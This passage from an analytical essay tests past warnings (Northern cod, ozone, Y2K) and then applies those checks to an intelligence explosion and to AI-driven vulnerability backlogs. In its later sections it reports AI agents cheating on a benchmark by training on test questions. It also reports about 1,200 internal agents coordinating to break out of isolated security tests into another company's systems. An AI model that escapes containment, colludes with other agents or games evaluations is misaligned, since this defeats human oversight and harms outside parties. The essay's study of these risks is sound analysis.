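Ministers expected the closure to last two years. It lasted 32, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*, which reports quotas of 18,000 tonnes in 2024, 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026. The latest quota is only about 7% of the 1968 catch. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) estimates that the spawning stock is 2.3 times the limit below which it would be at risk of serious harm (range 1.4 to 3.7), and gives a 70% probability that the stock is in the healthy zone. The department lowered that limit in 2023, so part of the apparent improvement since the worst years comes from the lower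 limit. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, fears that the larger quota puts the recovery at risk.

### The ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans because they are stable and don't burn. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this stability made them dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then break down another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another substance binds it. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, so the danger was that chlorine would destroy it faster than sunlight could replace it.

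Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. Scientists discovered the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to restrict ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that every country has ratified the protocol. Levels of these chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the hole appeared.

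To call the warning *averted*, we need to know what would have happened without the treaty. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which production of the chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. In their simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapsed to almost nothing between 2053 and 2058. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers. The assumed growth rate is the weak point, since producers might have limited production without a treaty. But if they had done so because of the science, the warning would still deserve the credit.

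We also need evidence that the cut in chemicals is causing the ozone layer to heal. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) compared the pattern of recovery with the patterns that falling chemical levels and natural variation would each produce, and attributed the recovery to the fall in chemicals.

The last full international assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

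The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. The 2026 hole averaged 9.6 million square miles, and would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels. NOAA's scientists still expect the layer to recover later this century.

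The delay in ozone recovery is more worrying than one bad season. The expected date for ozone-depleting chemicals to return to pre-1980 levels moved from 2049 in a 2006 report to 2066 in the 2022 one, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*. Part of the cause is that the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators assumed that 0.5% of these would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual figure at 3.6% and calculates that leaks at that rate could delay recovery in the mid-latitudes by seven years (range six to eleven). The University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* puts full recovery in that case at around 2073.

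### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. People worried that programmers could not repair all the faulty code before a fixed deadline. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. When the date came, little broke, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one.

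Comparing big spenders with small ones supports the sceptics. Italy, Russia and South Korea did far less to prepare than the United States and Britain, and had no more trouble. Within the United States, an estimated 1.5 million small businesses did nothing. If systems had failed at one in a thousand of them, 1,500 firms would have needed help. On 3 January 2000 the federal agency for small businesses received about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly the usual number, though some firms in trouble presumably called a technician instead. In 2005 the economist John Quiggin argued from such comparisons that, for many systems, waiting and fixing whatever failed would have been cheaper.

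But the comparison has a serious flaw, because places that spent little benefited from places that spent a lot. Once a software company had corrected a product for its American customers, its Italian customers could use the correction too. Small firms and poorer countries also had fewer of the old, custom-written programs in which the fault was common. The low spenders' experience therefore shows that much of the additional local spending was unnecessary, but not what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

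Faults that were missed show the danger was real in some systems. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, a program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. A bank whose old programs miscalculated interest on millions of accounts would have faced serious problems that January. The fairest verdict is probably *averted* for large, old systems of that kind and *failed* for the predictions that electricity, food supplies and household equipment would break down.

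### What separates the cases

The table puts these three cases beside eight from earlier sections.

| Warning | What decided it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite population in 2026 | Growth slowed long before the limit | Failed |
| Mass famine in the 1970s | Harvests grew as fast as population | Failed |
| Future shock | Toffler gave no limit and no clear outcome | None possible |
| Collapse in the standard run of *The Limits to Growth* | Whether capacity responds to scarcity | Open |
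| Loss of the ozone layer | A treaty reversed the growth in chemicals | Averted |
| Collapse of northern cod | Cod could not breed as fast as fleets caught them | Vindicated |
| Computer failures in 2000 | Repairs finished in time, and many faults were minor | Part averted, part failed |
| Shortage of intensive care in Lombardy | Patients increased faster than beds | Vindicated |
| New York's need for 140,000 hospital beds | Growth slowed, and the models were too pessimistic | Part averted, part failed |
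| Chinese imports and American jobs | Harm was lasting but local | Vindicated for exposed districts, largely failed for the nation |
| Collapse of the Atlantic circulation | Nobody can locate the threshold | Open |

A measured supply close to its limit is an unreliable sign that a warning will prove right. It mostly means that the outcome will be known soon. Lombardy's doctors could count their free beds, and their warning was right. India's food supply also looked close to its limit in 1966, but the famine forecast failed. In Canada, official estimates made the cod stock look safer than it was.

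The lack of a substitute is a better guide, and it also separated the whalers from India's wheat farmers. Nothing could replace breeding cod, and a patient who can't breathe can't use an ordinary bed. It also matters whether people can replace the cause of the pressure. Nothing can replace the ozone layer, but industry found substitutes for CFCs, which made the treaty affordable.

Whether capacity grew more slowly than the change it had to absorb almost perfectly separates the warnings that came true from those that didn't, but only because this test nearly restates the claim. In 1968 Ehrlich would have said that India's capacity to feed its people was growing too slowly. The test is useful only if someone can give a reason, known in advance, why capacity can't grow faster. There was such a reason for cod, since fishery managers can't make fish mature faster, but not for Indian wheat.

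A known mechanism helps less than one might expect in judging a warning. The chemistry of chlorine made the ozone warning credible before anyone had measured a loss. When Ehrlich warned of famine, everyone knew how famine kills, but he gave no mechanism that would stop harvests from growing.

The warnings that proved right were also narrow, covering one fish stock, one Italian region and some American districts, while those that most clearly failed covered the whole world or most of its poor countries. A large system usually has spare capacity somewhere and more kinds of substitute to try, so narrow scope may matter mainly because it leaves fewer alternatives. Ozone fits that explanation, since the warning was global and well founded, and the atmosphere has no substitute. The New York forecast is harder to explain, because it was narrow and still far too high.

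Each of these cases was chosen because it shows one premise at work, so the fact that two of the eleven warnings came true outright doesn't mean that about a fifth of all warnings do. The cases are also too few to test five features properly, and they were chosen after their outcomes were known. To estimate a base rate, someone would have to set a rule for selecting cases first and then follow every case that fits it, such as every fish stock that scientists judged overfished in 1980.

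Even then, the answer would depend on the reference class, the set of past cases with which we compare the new one. Someone judging the inshore fishermen's warning in 1988 could have dismissed it after comparing it with predictions that the world would run out of metals or food, or taken it very seriously after comparing it with the history of whaling. Whaling was the better match because slow breeding and a race to catch what was left decided both outcomes. Fears of coffee and fears of AI, by contrast, have little in common besides fear. The drawback of a closely matched class is that it is small. If it has only five cases, one different outcome changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

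## Apply the checks to an intelligence explosion

No past case closely matches an intelligence explosion, so most of the evidence must come from the mechanism and from recent measurements. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

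Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this conclusion relies on repetition, with each machine designing the next. Repetition alone isn't enough, because the gains could shrink. If the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the fourth 2.5% better than the third, and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21% better than the first.

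The modern version of the argument is that better software alone could set off the explosion, with no increase in computing power. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain why software matters most in the near term. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, but new chips take years of construction and manufacturing. (The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.)

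Chan and colleagues also estimate the size of an automated workforce. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day, so those computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would stop serving its customers. Even a tenth of the estimate would far exceed the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies now employ.

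### The threshold

Write *A* for the quality of the software and *E* for research effort. The usual model is

d*A*/d*t* = *E*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*).

The exponent *λ* measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress. Doubling the effort doubles the pace if *λ* is 1, but less than doubles it if *λ* is lower, because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality, *E*^*λ*/*A*^*β*, which rises with effort and falls as researchers use up the easier ideas.

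While people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, *E* is proportional to *A*, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers that can run on the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*), so progress accelerates only if *λ* is greater than *β*, or equivalently if *r* = *λ*/*β* exceeds 1. In that case growth is hyperbolic, because this is the equation von Foerster fitted to population, with *λ* − *β* in place of *k*.

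The ratio *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At *r* = 1.2, doubling the effort makes the software 2.3 times as good, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort. At *r* = 0.8, it makes the software only 1.7 times as good, so progress slows.

Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months and *β* is 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before.

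| *r* | Fifth doubling (months) | Tenth doubling (months) | All ten doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21 | 42 | 242 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| 1.2 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 70 |
| 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 26 |

Crossing the threshold changes the early pace of progress only slightly. The first three doublings take 35 months at *r* = 1.05 and 37 months at *r* = 0.95, so an observer could hardly tell which side of the threshold AI research was on.

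The initial pace can also matter more than *r*. If automation first makes research ten times faster, every figure in the table shrinks to a tenth. Ten doublings at *r* = 0.8 then take 24 months, compared with 70 months at *r* = 1.2 without the initial jump. A thousandfold improvement in two years is therefore possible even when *r* is below 1 and progress can't keep accelerating by itself.

### Estimates of r

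*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* for three fields of AI. It uses the number of published papers as a measure of research effort and compares its growth with estimates of how fast software became more efficient. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9.

Ho and Whitfill also measured effort using OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers since late 2022. Computing grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so total effort grew at about 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, and dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an *r* of 0.96.

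All these figures cover a period when computing power grew quickly. In a software-only explosion, computing power stays fixed and only research labour grows. If computing contributes two-thirds of research effort, extra labour has only a third of the effect, so Ho and Whitfill divide each estimate by three.

| Data | *r* | Range (90%) | *r* with computing power fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.63 |
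| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 0.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 | 0.40 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | not given | 0.32 |

After this correction, only the very top of the range for language models is still above 1. The correction depends on the disputed assumption that labour can partly replace computing power.

The data are weak too. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as a computer vision technique that language models now use widely. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant. Economists built the model for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a research workforce that grows a thousandfold.

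Chan and colleagues used the paper-based estimates to project what would happen after full automation. They averaged the three fields to get *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

A *λ* of 1.40 is suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Most models of this kind cap *λ* at 1, since researchers get in each other's way. Keeping the same *r* but lowering *λ* to 1 lengthens the projected time from 17 months to about 23. That is still very fast, so the projection depends much less on *λ* than on whether *r* exceeds 1 and whether there are other bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues assume for this calculation that there are none.

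### Can labour replace computing power?

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A million extra researchers might design small experiments so well that they need few large ones, or they might spend their time waiting for computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether researchers and computing power can substitute for each other, using the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If companies respond by buying far more computing per researcher, the two are probably substitutes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce computing, and if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress.

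Whitfill and Wu got an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an explosion. But the largest models also grew in those years, so an experiment at nearly full scale needed more and more computing power. When they counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

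The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also applied a single figure, for how OpenAI divided its computing between research and training in 2024, to every company and year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so that version's result could be badly wrong.

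Even if computing power eventually limits software progress, that progress may accelerate greatly first. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, considers a case with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of perfect AI researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. That limit is a bottleneck in the economic sense, but regulators would still face decades of progress in a year.

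### Two conditions instead of one

The standard model treats a better researcher as equivalent to some number of worse ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of a star researcher. He therefore divides AI progress into capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all) and efficiency (how much of that work it does per unit of computing power).

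Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less compute, but the tasks left to people still limit the pace. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Each condition has its own version of *r*, and the lower one decides the result.

The computing power needed for a given task has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the research staff of leading laboratories has grown by a factor of about 2.4. In continuous rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so efficiency has grown 1.07 times as fast as research staff.

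For capability, Tadepalli used tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In Tadepalli's calculation, each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. The lengths have grown quickly, so the capability figure is well above 1 even though he attributes only 46% of the growth to software.

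| | Best estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49% figure is the share of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations in which both conditions held. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs came from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

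The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that differ by a factor of more than ten. One estimate, based on the falling price of running AI models, is that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year, which gives efficiency returns of 1.36. Another includes only improvements that help at any scale, which come to about 9% a year and give returns of 0.10. In the second estimate, software became 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computing power. If companies stopped adding computing power, much of this progress might not continue.

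The model leaves out training runs and the computing power needed for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Both omissions make an explosion look more likely than it is. The model also leaves out the full automation of research, and AI with better judgement than any person about which ideas to pursue. This last omission makes an explosion look less likely than it is.

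### What AI already does in AI research

The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from 2023. Chan and colleagues put the recent doubling time at about three months and note that, at this pace, AI would complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

One check is whether the growth will last. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Once this training takes up a sizeable share of their computing power, they can't keep scaling it up as fast.

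The timing and likely cause of the speed-up also make it poor evidence of feedback. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index of AI abilities to April 2024, long before AI did much research by itself. People invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the acceleration in three of four measures to them.

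Anthropic tried to measure automation directly by dividing its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time spent on it, and having its own models rate how automated each one was. By this estimate, its model Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026 under high-level human supervision, up from about 1% in March. If AI did that 26% instantly and staff spent all their time on the other 74%, the company would get 35% more done. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller, if the automated tasks matter least.

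AI handles some parts of research much better than others. In tests published in July 2026, AI agents could do the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of a research project. A second model failed in the same ways. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some OpenAI debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Progress is fast on some kinds of work. *ImportAI 449* describes a test from early 2026 in which AI agents finished training partly trained models. The best agent scored 23.2%, up from 9.9% for an agent from the previous September. Human teams scored 51.1%, and the untouched models scored 7.5%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, which is a reason to be wary of any measure that AI can influence. A few months later, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol do this kind of training on a smaller model, Luna, from a rather vague prompt, according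 to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, fits these mixed results. It compares ideas to apples hanging at different heights, with AI able to pick any apple up to a certain height. A huge number of AI researchers would strip the lower branches quickly, and progress would then slow until AI could reach higher. Their example is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI systems have contributed some improvements, but people came up with one of the deepest, a new training algorithm called Muon that cut the training time by 21%.

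### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

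Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had been growing at 1.9 times the old rate (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

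Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR took no payment from the company and had the right to disclose that redactions had happened, which makes the conclusion more credible than a company's own announcement.

A doubled pace of progress implies a much bigger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works backwards from the doubled pace to the labour needed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose, as in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, that half of past progress came from more computing power and half from better software. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to triple for the total to double. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better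 software, tripling software progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own estimate is about ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally.

These steps magnify any error in the first figure. If the overall pace has risen by a factor of 1.3, the same assumptions imply only 2.6 times as much labour, and if it has tripled, they imply 25 times as much.

Such a large gain doesn't require AI to do important research by itself. According to Globaia's summary of METR's report, the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. Even if AI never has a good research idea, a researcher who no longer has to write code or watch over experiments can try many more ideas.

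Mowshowitz (2026), one of the readers who went much further than the report, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. But one doubling of the pace is weak evidence about *r*, because adding a lot of labour speeds up research whether *r* is 0.5 or 1.5. The difference appears only afterwards, when the pace either fades or keeps rising without further help. Anthropic's computing power was also growing throughout, so nobody has yet observed the case that the threshold describes. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation are not yet self-sustaining but are probably approaching that point.

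### The sceptics

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that believers in an intelligence explosion rely on growth assumptions they haven't justified. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. The standard example is improvement in computer chips, where keeping up the historical pace takes more than 18 times as much research effort as it did in the early 1970s.

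That example is weaker than it sounds. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of effort, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over the same period. The returns to research effort were therefore around 5, far above the threshold, even though each improvement became harder. Chan and colleagues caution, however, that such figures count spending on equipment as well as labour, so the returns to labour alone must have been lower. Returns are certain to diminish in either case, so the argument has to be about how steeply.

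Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in abilities such as playing chess. But a chess rating doesn't measure how much more research a better system could do. Ho and Whitfill argue that *r* would be lower if researchers measured output as intelligence, which has probably grown much more slowly than efficiency. They add that *r* would be higher if a little more intelligence makes a researcher far more productive.

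Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, predicts that AI will become reliable at a great many tasks where it now often fails, but that there will be no intelligence explosion because engineers will still work under much the same constraints. METR's finding is evidence against a steady pace, at least at one company, but it doesn't refute Lambert's point about constraints, because some may appear only after AI has removed the others.

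Training data could limit an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. But in mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from whether they worked, and AI research has many tasks of that kind. Biology has fewer, because checking an answer may take months in a laboratory.

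Time is another constraint. A large training run can take three months, but at *r* = 1.9 the formula implies that the tenth doubling of software quality takes about a day. Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. A minimum time per round would therefore rule out literally infinite growth, which hardly anyone expects. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a long time, because each round could bring a bigger improvement than the last. Companies can also improve a finished model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch.

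### The five premises

The first premise is that the rate of change keeps rising until it exceeds what people can absorb. There is good evidence that the rate has risen so far, but it is uncertain whether it will rise that far. The doubled pace METR reports is a real acceleration, though perhaps smaller than the headline figure. The estimates of *r* lie on both sides of 1, and the best-known correction for fixed computing power lowers nearly all of them below 1. However, computing power isn't fixed at present, and a large initial jump could bring many years' worth of progress even if *r* is below 1. A short period of much faster progress therefore looks more likely than a self-sustaining one.

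Anthropic's safety policy has a testable version of this premise. It sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest pace of overall progress the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra reports that Anthropic has told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and she thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

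On capacity, the second premise, there is almost nothing to put into a calculation. The capacity that matters most here is people's ability to check and correct AI systems, and none of the estimates of *r* measure it. Chan and colleagues report that recent systems have become harder to oversee, and that people who do less of the research may lose the skill to spot its faults. They also note that AI could speed up safety research. To compare the two, someone would have to measure both in the same unit, such as the number of consequential changes that AI makes in a month and the number that people can properly review. (Whether governments and employers can adjust is a separate question, for the next section.)

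The third premise requires a threshold past which something breaks, but *r* = 1 only separates progress that speeds up from progress that slows down, and progress can speed up without breaking anything. The threshold might be a level of ability or a speed, and nobody has located either one. If the breakdown comes at a certain level of ability, for instance when a system can evade every attempt to shut it down, an *r* of 0.8 would only delay it. If it comes at a certain speed, for instance when new systems arrive faster than people can test them, a slower pace would prevent it.

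The evidence for the fourth premise, grave and lasting harm, is therefore separate from the evidence for acceleration. Chan and colleagues argue that an explosion would leave less time to prepare for dangers such as engineered viruses, could weaken human control of AI, and could let one company or state overpower the rest. They say it could also bring medical cures forward by years or decades. Their most concrete evidence about control is an incident in which roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents coordinated during security tests that were meant to be isolated and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That happened at the present pace of progress, so it is a reason to worry about control whatever the value of *r*.

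The fifth premise, that past success doesn't carry over, at least has a specific reason behind it. Better computer chips have long helped engineers design better chips, but engineers still did most of the designing, so their number limited the pace. An AI that can replace researchers removes that limit. This reason gets stronger as AI takes over more of the work, but people still led about three-quarters of it at Anthropic in August.

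## Apply the checks to society's adjustment to AI

People already have to deal with AI systems, so it is easier to test whether institutions are adjusting in time than whether an intelligence explosion will happen. But "institutions" is too broad a category for a single test. A hospital's computer staff, a graduate looking for a first job, a journal referee and a legislator absorb different things, measured in different units. The claim is therefore four claims, about repairing software, finding work, checking knowledge and making law. The evidence that change is outrunning the capacity to absorb it is much better for some of these than for others.

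### Software flaws and the speed of repair

In security, the inflow is the number of software flaws that people find and somebody has to fix. Most get an entry in a public catalogue called CVE. Atkinson's *Security Stagflation* reports that in June 2026 FIRST, an association of security teams, forecast about 66,000 new entries for the year, or 181 a day. By 9 November there were already 93,450, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). AI is only part of the reason. FIRST also points to a large rise in notices from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to older, previously uncatalogued flaws.

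Analysts have to sort these entries before anyone can decide which are urgent. Those at the US National Vulnerability Database processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but new entries arrived even faster. In April 2026 the database stopped trying to process every entry promptly and began to prioritize vulnerabilities known to be under attack and those in critical software. New and processed entries are counted in the same units, so we can measure that arrivals exceeded the capacity to process them.

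The next limit is installing the repairs. The US cybersecurity agency lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports how more than 13,000 organisations studied by the telecoms company Verizon handled those flaws. The median organisation had 16 of them to fix in 2025, up from 11 the year before, while the share that organisations fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%. Multiplying each year's median by its share gives about four flaws fully fixed per organisation in both years. The calculation is rough, because it mixes a median with an overall share, but it suggests that capacity did not grow while the load rose by almost half.

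*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts every copy of a listed flaw on every machine. Abbasi works for Qualys, a security vendor that supplied data to Verizon. He suggests that repair by human teams may have reached a limit like the speed of light, and his figures can be used to test that claim.

| Copies of listed flaws, in millions | First of four years | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
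| Total | 69 | 296 | 527 |
| Still open after 28 days | 31 | 80 | 184 |
| Closed within 28 days | 38 | 216 | 343 |

Repairs within four weeks grew ninefold over the period, slightly more than the load did. They fell behind only in the last year, when they grew by 59% and the load by 78%. That is a bad year, but it doesn't look like a fixed limit. (Some of the growth in both may come from Qualys scanning more machines.)

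Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the latest surge in discovery. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. By the company's count for 22 May, preserved in a message by Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 1,596 flaws had been reported to open-source projects and 97 had been patched. By 2 November, the dashboard listed 5,087 reported and 629 patched (Anthropic, 2026). Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and patched about 23 flaws a week. The number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, to almost 4,500. The share patched doubled to 12%, though that may only be because maintainers had had more time to patch the flaws reported earlier.

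VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts far fewer repairs, at 217. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this covers only the flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 figure covers every flaw for which the maintainers have published a patch, whether or not they answered the report. Both figures leave out most of the potential work. Most of the nearly 38,000 findings from Anthropic's models have not reached a maintainer, largely because people must check them first. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, but they can't ask that of attackers.

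### Does the backlog do harm?

An unrepaired flaw does damage only if someone uses it. FIRST found that about 7% of this year's entries were either known targets or likely to become targets soon, and Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reports that the amount of urgent patching has stayed flat. A mid-year count by Cisco Talos (2026) found that the list of flaws known to have been used in attacks had grown by only 13%. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

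These figures cover the first half of the year, and the autumn looks worse. On 3 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, although experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with discoveries (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

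All the weaknesses behind those attacks were old. The attackers used AI agents to search for mistakes such as a forgotten password key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years. So AI can make a backlog more dangerous without adding anything to it. An organisation that left a flaw open for five years took a small risk when nobody was likely to look for it, and that risk grew when searching took less effort.

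The NCSC published no count of attacks, so nobody can compare the rise with what defenders can handle. It said that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that the attackers' tools are easy to detect for now. But good practice doesn't always help. Atkinson cites a Google estimate that attackers now start using a flaw, on average, seven days *before* a patch exists. When that happens, patching faster comes too late, and the defender needs some other barrier.

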